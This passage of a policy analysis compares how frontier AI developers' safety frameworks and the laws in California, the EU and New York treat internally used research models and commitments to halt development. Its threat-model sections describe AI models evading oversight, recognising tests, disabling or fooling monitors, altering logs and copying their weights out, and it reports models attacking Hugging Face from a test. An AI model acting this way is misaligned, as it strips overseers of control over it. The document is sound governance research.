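| Response to a rival's weaker safeguards | None | OpenAI may lower its own, under conditions |
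| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing when OpenAI deems it warranted |

Version 2 made the Critical threshold for AI research much harder to reach. A model that found a twofold efficiency gain by itself would have been Critical under the Beta but might only be High under version 2.

Version 2 also weakened the promise of outside checks, although *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new wording as more honest because OpenAI had ignored its earlier commitment to audits. Mowshowitz thought version 2 was a step backwards overall. For a model used only in-house, it is better described as a broader set of rules that requires a halt later.

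### A research model that stays inside OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has the model from the test case, which does most of its AI research and will never be released. The framework would almost certainly cover it as a significant in-house agent that extends the capability frontier. The model would be rated High in self-improvement, because it helps researchers more than giving each of them a mid-career assistant would. OpenAI would have to protect it from theft but could keep using and improving it.

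A model this good at programming might well be High in cybersecurity too. OpenAI would then need safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale. Even on the company's narrower reading, it would need them if the model could work alone for long periods, which it probably could. These safeguards are the main protection for the research agent, so that protection would depend on how good the agent is at hacking. If it were excellent at designing training methods but mediocre at hacking, the misalignment requirement would not clearly apply.

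The model might do most of the research without reaching the Critical threshold. Suppose it does 70% of the work in almost no time and people do the other 30% at their 2024 speed. Research then takes 30% as long as before, so it runs about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3). To reach a fivefold pace, the model would have to do at least 80% of the work. Researchers freed from the automated work could speed up the rest, but they couldn't shorten an experiment that has to run for three weeks.

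If the model did become Critical, OpenAI would have to halt "further development", even though it had no plan to release anything. The Beta's halting rule referred to "that model", but version 2 doesn't limit the halt in this way, so it should also cover work on a successor. The danger OpenAI describes is a faster rate of AI research, which would remain if the company stopped training the model but let the model go on building the next one.

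It is less clear whether employees could use the model for other work during the halt. Section 4.4 is titled "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but its text requires safeguards only "during development" and sets no separate condition for internal use. Outsiders might not hear of the halt, because OpenAI promised to publish its findings only for "major deployments".

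## Laws that require developers to address internal use, 2025–2026

For most of 2025, no law in force required an AI developer to follow its own safety framework. California's SB 53 introduced that duty when it took effect on 1 January 2026, and from August 2026 the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules with fines. Both sets of rules cover some internal use. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a policy on internal use, but each developer decides whether its policy requires a halt. The EU's Code of Practice includes a duty to stop, but it may not apply to a model that is never released outside the company.

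### The frameworks at the end of 2025

A law that makes companies follow their own policies is weak if those policies are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For each company, the study gives a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

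Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The remaining marks were for commitments that no company had fully made.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A clear tolerance might be a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. The frameworks instead used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so outsiders can't show that a company has exceeded its tolerance. *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, also found that OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose its thresholds and that xAI's two numerical limits weren't connected to any particular safeguards.

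Stelling and colleagues described measures against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing open research questions instead. This is a serious gap for internal use. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

The study acknowledges its limits. It scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Low scores are also natural in a young field when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But unwritten good practices are a weaker defence of a low score once a law makes the written framework enforceable, because a company can drop them without breaking its framework.

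### What companies said about internal testing

Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI answered questions from the Future of Life Institute about broad internal deployment, meaning use by much of a company's staff. OpenAI said that models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need additional safeguards during development whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models. It didn't mention models below Critical, although version 2 of its Preparedness Framework already required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models at the High level for cybersecurity.

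One of the other two companies had formal requirements for internal deployment that were less strict than its requirements for release, and the other had no formal requirements.

The companies' safeguards differed just as much. One company listed filters against misuse, time-limited access to helpful-only models, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that could edit suspicious outputs. Another listed only the logs. Logs help investigators reconstruct an incident but don't prevent one unless somebody reads them in time.

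The timing of external tests also varied. One company completed its tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) before broad internal deployment. Another completed its external tests after much of its staff had started using the model.

### What SB 53 requires developers to write

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

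Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't require the company to have released the model, so a developer can't avoid the law by keeping its models in-house.

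A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Three of them matter most for in-house models:

- how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally"
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

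SB 53 requires developers to address more about internal use than most of the voluntary frameworks did, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. But the law doesn't define "extensively", so a developer could argue that use by a small research team doesn't count as extensive, even if the team directs thousands of agents. The law also sets no minimum standard for the safeguards and lets developers choose their own thresholds.

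Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover faster AI research itself, so a developer whose model took over its research would have to consider the consequences under SB 53 only if the developer could foresee them leading to one of these harms.

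### What California learns about internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. A developer must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, only when it deploys a new model, so it need not publish one for a model it uses only internally.

The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, and a bill analysis from the California Legislature lists the removal of that provision among the late amendments.

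Regular reports on internal use are still an advance, because regulators elsewhere had mostly seen models only at release. However, the reports may come too late to influence a decision. If a developer starts using a model in early January and reports at the end of March, its staff may have used the model for almost three months before the state receives anything. The state also gets only a summary of the assessment, and SB 53 doesn't give the Office power to reject that summary.

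Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For an in-house research agent, the most relevant kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that altered its logs to hide an unapproved experiment might qualify, depending on how dangerous the experiment was.

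Under this provision, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft of even its most capable in-house model until somebody was hurt.

The state can also learn about problems from employees. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. The protection would also not cover an engineer who uses a research agent every day but has no responsibility for safety, though other labour laws might help.

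### A duty to keep promises

SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a promise in a framework to stop training or using a model is enforceable. The law itself does not require a developer to stop doing either.

SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises in their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that has promised to stop training once a model can automate most of its research must stop at that point, while one that has promised only a review by senior executives can continue after the review. Meta and xAI faced this incentive when they rewrote their frameworks between December 2025 and June 2026.

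The first developer could also change its policy. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If on 2 March the company deleted its promise to stop, the public might not know until 1 April, and SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in between. The justification requirement is still useful, because the company would have to explain publicly why it no longer intended to stop.

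Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Stelling and colleagues add that it's legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, especially if the framework is vaguely worded.

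SB 53's penalty section provides for fines but not for court orders to stop training. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, it sought injunctions under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

### The EU's duty to stop

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties are mandatory, and providers can show that they meet them by following the Code of Practice or using another adequate method. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code "a voluntary tool" in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

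The central rule is Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the Code promises to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must take measures to make them acceptable before proceeding.

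This rule differs from SB 53 because a signatory can't satisfy it merely by describing a process and following it. It also covers training, internal use and release. If a model's risk is unacceptable and the signatory can't reduce it, continuing to train the model or use it internally would break the commitment, even if the signatory has no plans to release it.

The Code lets each company decide what risk is acceptable, but limits how it can do so. For the main systemic risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also allow a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that people get around. A company that followed these rules closely would avoid some of the faults that Stelling and colleagues found in the voluntary frameworks. For example, OpenAI would need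 a test for its "superhuman research-scientist agent".

The specific steps in Measure 4.2 focus more on the market than its opening sentence does. They include keeping a model off the market, restricting its release or recalling it, adding mitigations, and repeating the risk assessment. They don't specifically include suspending training or taking the model away from employees. A company might argue that it could keep using the model while it worked on mitigations, but this would conflict with its promise to proceed only once the risk is acceptable.

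The Code's governance requirements also cover who makes these decisions. One way to meet them is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't responsible for research or product development. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework.

### Whether the Code covers a model used only in-house

The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which usually means making it available to customers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model also counts as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Freshfields lists internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, alongside cloud services and mobile apps.

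A model used internally to process European customers' insurance claims would clearly be a candidate. A model that only does AI research is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that the research isn't essential to any service the company currently provides. A regulator could reply that the company will sell a model in Europe that it could not have built without the research model. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

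The Code applies more clearly if the company plans to release the model later, because it then covers the model's whole life, including development before release. During development, the company must run "lighter-touch" tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain scale or the model gets access to new tools. But a full assessment is generally due only before the model goes on the market, so a company could use the model internally for months having run only the lighter tests.

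Companies may also have to disclose some use of an in-house research agent when they report on other models. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on it. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. If the company plans to use an unreleased agent to improve a released model, the AI Office should learn something about that work, though not necessarily how dangerous the agent is.

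Signatories must report serious incidents faster than California requires. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it injures nobody. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment removed this prohibition when it replaced the original text with one modelled on California's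 law.

New York's amended bill covers the same internal-use topics as California's SB 53 but is stricter in several places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach it. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months unless the regulator agrees to a different schedule. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

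New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Failure to file could therefore stop work on a model used only inside the company. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so its contents would not give the state grounds to stop work on a model because it is dangerous.

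| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a model used only in-house? | Yes | Only if the use counts as placing the model on the market | Yes, if the company develops or operates it at least partly in New York |
| What must the developer write? | A public framework that addresses internal use | A framework that takes account of models it develops, sells or uses | A public framework that addresses internal use in detail |
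| What must it report about internal use? | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Past and expected uses, in a report due before release | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Must it ever stop? | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if it finds the systemic risk unacceptable | Only if its own framework requires it, or if it hasn't filed its disclosure statement |

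For the model in the test case, California and New York would require a published policy and regular confidential summaries. Neither state would require the developer to stop using the model internally unless the developer's own framework did. The EU might require more, if its rules apply to the model.

### OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI had already promised to halt development if a model reached Critical in AI self-improvement. After SB 53 took effect, it mattered which document contained that promise. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (the same title as Microsoft's). OpenAI designated it as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its EU Code framework.

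When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document would apply relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. OpenAI also said that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the amount of computing used to train a model.

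This division makes sense because a company may want to try stricter rules without risking a fine each time it revises them, and regulators need a document that follows their categories. It also means that a promise can remain in OpenAI's public policy without appearing in the document the company offers for legal compliance.

### Internal use and loss of control in the new document

OpenAI applies its risk process to covered models that it has released. It applies the process to internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI doesn't explain which cases.

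California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's process applies to only that one internal risk. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would also create a risk from internal use, even if the model didn't evade anyone's oversight. OpenAI addresses some of these other risks separately by screening staff, limiting and monitoring access to unreleased models, and running models in sandboxes with restricted outside connections.

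The new document treats AI self-improvement as one possible source of loss of control, not as a separate category. It divides loss of control into three tiers.

| Tier | Ability to do the work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
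| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

The tiers describe stealth as well as skill. This makes sense for loss of control, because a capable model is more dangerous if nobody can tell what it is doing, but it makes the tiers a poor measure of automated research. The model in the test case might work as well as an expert while leaving its reasoning easy to read. It would then have the skill for Tier 2 without the stealth, and OpenAI doesn't specify how it would classify such a model. The tiers also have no equivalent of the fivefold research pace in the Preparedness Framework, so a large acceleration of OpenAI's research would not in itself move a model up a tier.

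OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. Strangely, self-improvement doesn't appear in the descriptions of any of them.

### Where the promise to halt went

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not include the commitment to halt development at Critical self-improvement. None of its tiers requires a halt, and it does not use "Critical" as the name of a capability level.

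The nearest equivalent is in section 2.5. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further mitigations reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This implies that OpenAI would withhold that approval if the risk were unacceptable, but the document explicitly rules out only deployment. It doesn't specify whether training must stop while OpenAI decides, or whether employees would lose access to the model.

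If a model met the Critical threshold for self-improvement and OpenAI kept training it without adequate safeguards, OpenAI would violate its Preparedness Framework. To show that OpenAI had also violated the framework it designated under SB 53, California would have to argue that OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable, or had failed to assess it properly, and that section 2.5 therefore prohibited further development. This would be much harder than showing that OpenAI had broken an explicit promise to halt.

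California could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is enforceable. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI writes that the Preparedness Framework and the newer document "together describe" its practices, and the newer document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. A court might conclude that both are enforceable, although OpenAI could answer that it had clearly named only one of them.

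SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If OpenAI publicly promised a halt it did not intend to carry out, the promise could violate the law. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely made the promise and later changed its mind would have a defence.

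In the EU, the published document is only a summary. Signatories must give the AI Office their full framework, including the mitigations required at each risk tier, and that version could include an unpublished commitment to halt development. Even without one, Measure 4.2 would commit OpenAI to continue development only while the risk was acceptable. For a research model that OpenAI never released, the measure would again apply only if in-house research counts as placing a model on the market.

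## Meta's and xAI's rewritten frameworks, December 2025 to June 2026

Meta and xAI rewrote their frameworks as the new laws came into force. xAI's version for California's SB 53 is dated 30 December 2025, and its version based on the EU Code is dated 30 June 2026. Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 7 April 2026. Neither company appears to have published a newer version.

Meta replaced its promise to stop developing a Critical model with a promise to continue only once tested safeguards were in place. It also began testing for automated AI research. xAI promised for the first time not to develop or use a model whose risks it found unacceptable, but removed its only numerical limits and its only sentence about reviewing internal use.

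### Loss of control at Meta

Meta's first framework covered only misuse. In version 2, Meta added loss of control, which it limits to cases where people have no feasible way to regain control of an AI system that could significantly affect the world.

Meta thought many of the disasters that might follow were unforeseeable, so it did not try to list them. It looked for controls that would have to fail before many such disasters could happen, and chose two: its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. Meta counts the loss of either as a catastrophic outcome.

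| What Meta could lose | Threat scenario | Ability the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before deployment | AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them | Doing an AI researcher's work autonomously and consistently |
| Evaluation before deployment | Tests consistently fail to predict how the model behaves once deployed | Recognising a test and changing its behaviour |
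| Monitoring during operation | The model disables or corrupts its monitors | Recognising monitoring and interfering with it |
| Monitoring during operation | The model adapts its behaviour to evade its monitors | Recognising monitoring and appearing to comply |

Meta's framework treats automated AI research as an ability that could lead to a catastrophic outcome, rather than as an outcome in itself. If a model took over Meta's research but the company's testers kept up with every new system, the first scenario would not have occurred. OpenAI's second framework, by contrast, treats a sustained fivefold increase in the pace of research as Critical even if the testers keep up.

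Meta is right to worry that fast research leaves nobody time to check the results. But Meta would have to judge for itself whether its testers had fallen behind, and it might not notice if their tests missed a new ability.

Meta left two other failures for later research because it didn't think it could measure them yet. In one, people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer review or override its decisions. In the other, a model escapes containment, for example by copying its own weights to outside computers. Three months later, containment failed at OpenAI when its models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Meta's cybersecurity tests might identify a model capable of such an attack, since breaking out usually takes hacking skill, but its loss of control thresholds do not yet cover escape.

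### How Meta tests for research ability

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first uses fairly simple tasks, and a model moves on to the second if, for example, it can consistently complete software engineering jobs that would take a professional two hours or more. In the second stage, Meta checks whether the model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or whether AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

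The test of research tasks is the more useful of the two because it sets a lower threshold than Amazon's full automation or OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent", and because Meta can run it before its staff have spent months using the model.

Meta measures acceleration by how quickly a model saturates new benchmarks, which means scoring too high for them to remain informative. Progress counts as substantially faster if the model saturates benchmarks within six months of their publication in several fields, such as mathematics and science. In each field, this must hold for at least two of the latest benchmarks released within 18 months.

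Suppose one mathematics benchmark appears in January and another in September. If the model saturates the first by June and the second by the following February, the pattern is complete 13 months after the first benchmark appeared. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, this measure could confirm a speed-up long after it began.

Outsiders can at least check scores on public benchmarks, but not OpenAI's estimate of its own research pace. However, the result depends on how hard the new benchmarks are. If test designers respond to faster AI progress by writing much harder questions, models will take longer to saturate them, and it will look normal.

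Meta also gives limits, which it describes as illustrative, for how a model that has passed the first stage tends to behave. The model should score at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark xAI uses, and at most 50% on a benchmark called Agent Misalignment. If the 40% refers to honesty, a model could lie on up to 60% of the questions and pass, which is even looser than the limit in xAI's first framework.

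If the second stage suggests that a model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It then rates the model High or Critical, but gives no numerical threshold between the two.

### Internal use as a kind of deployment

Meta's first framework was inconsistent about whether its release rules covered internal use. In version 2, Meta lists internal deployment as one of five kinds of deployment and defines it as making a model available only to Meta personnel. The other four are access for vetted outsiders, a trial with a small share of users, release in Meta's products and publication of the weights. Meta records which kind it plans for each frontier model. It acknowledges that loss of control may be about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind.

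Before deployment, Meta assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Another passage of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director may not be able to approve a model alone. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director, so the people who build Meta's models are less separate from the people who assess them than the EU Code encourages.

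Read literally, these rules are stricter on internal use than those of any other developer covered so far. Meta promises to deploy a High model only if the company has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. Since deployment includes internal deployment, employees could not use a High model until those safeguards were validated.

Two clauses weaken this reading. Meta writes that not all of its requirements apply to every kind of deployment, but it doesn't list the exceptions. The section on chemical and biological risks only rules out deploying a High model "externally" without strong evidence that the safeguards work. The section on loss of control has no such limit, so the stricter reading is more convincing there.

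Meta also presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after "non-material" changes, including new tools. For example, Meta might approve a model for answering engineers' questions and later connect it to the software that runs training experiments. If Meta considered the connection non-material, the model would keep its old rating even though it could now do much more damage.

The public would learn little about any of this at the time. Meta publishes a preparedness report, its account of a model's risks and safeguards, when it releases the model in its products or publishes the weights. For internal use, it commits to assessing catastrophic risk regularly but to giving authorities a summary only "as appropriate". SB 53 requires such summaries regardless. If Meta later releases the model, the preparedness report must include evidence about risks observed during internal deployment.

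### What happened to the promise to stop

In 2025, Meta wrote that if a model reached the Critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". In the matching sentence of version 2, Meta promises only to take the measures in its table of risk thresholds.

| | Meta's framework of 2025 | Meta's framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | The same, or its continued development "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario" |
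| Response to Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| When development may continue | Once Meta has identified adequate mitigations | Once safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" |
| Response to High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who keeps access | A core research team at High; a small number of experts at Critical | No named group; tighter controls on access to the weights |

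The new condition is stricter than the old one, although its label sounds much weaker. Under the old text, Meta could resume training once it had identified mitigations, even if it had not built them yet. Under the new one, Meta "will only continue development" if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that working safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. Meta could therefore avoid a pause only if it had prepared those safeguards in advance.

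The new test will probably also lead Meta to rate more models Critical. A model substantially contributes to a scenario if it is "a material factor", a much lower bar than enabling something that would not otherwise happen. The test also covers the risk from continued development, so Meta can no longer avoid a Critical rating just by proposing a narrower release.

The word "uniquely" also allowed a rival's dangerous model to lower the standard for Meta's own models, a problem Meta has partly fixed. The cybersecurity scenarios now compare an attack's cost or speed with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. However, the comparison group in Meta's uplift studies still has access to existing AI models.

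Meta's table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the explanation below it requires them to be reduced to Moderate or lower. Only the explanation gives outsiders a standard they could hold Meta to.

Meta also concedes in the explanation that the security a Critical model needs, including strict limits on access to the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires a larger team. If so, a Critical rating would stop development in practice, despite the label "Develop with Mitigations". The label is consistent with the security requirement only if Meta first restricts access to the model and then widens it again after its safeguards have lowered the risk.

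The change to access is a clearer loss of protection. Meta limited who could access a dangerous model in its 2025 framework, but in 2026 it promises only tighter control of the weights, which doesn't stop employees from using the model through an internal service. Meta also kept the qualifier that protections for Critical models need only be "commercially practicable".

Meta replaced a stop that was easy to lift with one that is conditional but harder to lift. Meta says that each update will include a justification, but the change log records the new wording without explaining it.

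### The delay of Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on X on 15 September 2026 that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security", according to the text of the post in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026).

ETV Bharat calls Muse an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. In either case, Meta delayed a release. Zuckerberg used the word "shipping" and did not say Meta had stopped training the model or withdrawn it from employees. The delay shows that Meta was willing to accept a commercial cost for safety, but not how it applies version 2, since Zuckerberg did not mention a risk threshold.

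Meta's staff were using AI in their own work around this time. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg described engineers building new apps in a fraction of the time it once took. He did not say which models they used.

In the September post, Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed "the significant majority of compute" to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. This is closer to a limit on automated research than anything in Meta's framework, but it limits only the share of computing power used for research, not the amount. If Meta used 70% of its computing power to serve people and 30% for research, it could double its total, and so double the amount available for research, while still meeting the commitment. The commitment also doesn't limit how much of the research AI may do.

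In the August essay, Zuckerberg warned that unnecessarily slowing American AI development could help rivals such as China (Sunnetci, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, 2026). He also proposed a safety governance mechanism involving an independent board (Huxiu, *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图*, 2026). If such a board could block internal deployment, it would be a stronger check than approval by Meta's own executives.

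### The test case at Meta

Version 2 covers the model in the test case because Meta counts highly capable models it is developing for internal deployment as frontier AI. A model that does most of the company's research could surely complete a senior research engineer's tasks. Meta would then have to decide whether the model could substantially contribute to research moving too fast for its testers to keep up.

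On a literal reading, if Meta rated the model High, employees could not use it until validated safeguards had reduced the risk to Moderate, though Meta could continue to train it. If Meta rated it Critical, training would also have to wait for the safeguards. The two ratings are hard to distinguish for this model because High depends on the possible effects of deployment and Critical on those of continued development, but a research model deployed in-house is a tool for development.

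The literal reading also closes a gap in the earlier frameworks, which could stop a company from training a dangerous model but still let it use such a model to build a successor. Meta would have to treat that use as internal deployment and apply the same safeguards.

It is unclear what safeguards would be enough. For loss of control, Meta plans to improve its detection of dangerous behaviour, ensure its models can still be monitored, prepare safety cases and track how much autonomous research speeds up AI progress. None of these measures would slow the research. Meta could limit the model's computing power or hold back each new system until testers had finished with the previous one, but it does not promise to do either.

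Meta could also argue that its testers, perhaps with AI assistance, were keeping up, so the model was only Moderate. Employees could then use it without specific safeguards against loss of control. Outsiders would have no public report to help them challenge that judgement unless Meta released the model.

### xAI's version for California

xAI (2025) kept most of its August text in the December framework, including its limits on restricted biology and chemistry answers and on dishonesty. In August, xAI had focused on malicious uses that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December, it adopted SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which halves the number of deaths and also counts serious injuries.

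The main addition on internal use in xAI's December text was one sentence: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." It partly restores a clause on "broad" internal deployment that xAI had included in its first draft and later dropped. In the draft, xAI aimed to have safeguards ready, but the December text requires only a review.

xAI did not specify who would carry out the review, what tests they would use or what result would prevent the rollout. Like SB 53, it also left "extensive" undefined. SB 53 still gives the sentence some force. If xAI gave a model to its whole staff without reviewing these risks, it would break its own framework. If it did the review and found serious problems, nothing in the sentence would stop it from going ahead.

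Its other measures were mostly options, as they had been in August, and it still made no promise to halt training.

### xAI's version for Europe

xAI (2026) organised its June framework around the four main risks in the EU Code: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which means using a model's persuasive ability to cause large-scale harm. AI research is not one of the four, and xAI does not mention it under loss of control.

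The new framework contains xAI's first commitment to stop. The company "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The wording closely follows the EU Code. The commitment covers training, release and internal use, so xAI could not avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

The next sentences are less firm, listing three things xAI "may" do to keep risks acceptable: limit a model's full functionality to trusted parties, add controls for particular kinds of users, and repeat the risk assessment. xAI left out two measures on the Code's own list, keeping a model off the market and recalling it. The three options also don't include pausing training or taking a model away from employees, although the general promise would require both if the risk were unacceptable.

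xAI's timing requirements are also loose. It requires evaluations before "wider deployment" and public release, so a small group of employees might start using a model first. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and "may" run smaller evaluations at other times, including when a model's "integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". Connecting a research agent to xAI's training code would fit that description well, but xAI would not have to run an evaluation.

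| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | "we review catastrophic risks": a commitment to review, with no consequence | "will only proceed" with use if risks are acceptable: a commitment that depends on xAI's judgement |
| AI research ability | "may publish" figures on AI-generated code: an option | No clause |
| Restricting access | Full functions "may be available to only a limited set" of trusted parties: an option | The same option |
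| Halting training | No clause | "will only proceed" with development if risks are acceptable: a commitment that depends on xAI's judgement |
| Shutting down a system | "may temporarily fully shut down": an option | The same option |

xAI also removed both numerical limits. It refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk but doesn't describe them. Its programming model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the old dishonesty limit in 2025, and readers could point to the number. Under the June framework, the same score would not breach any published limit. xAI may have given the EU's AI Office a fuller version with the tiers in it, since the Code requires measurable ones, but the public can't use that version to check xAI's decisions.

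Parts of xAI's framework did improve. In December, xAI claimed to protect its models only against thieves without state backing. In June, it promised to maintain a security goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. It also replaced an option to notify the authorities of an imminent threat with a commitment to send them incident reports when the law requires it.

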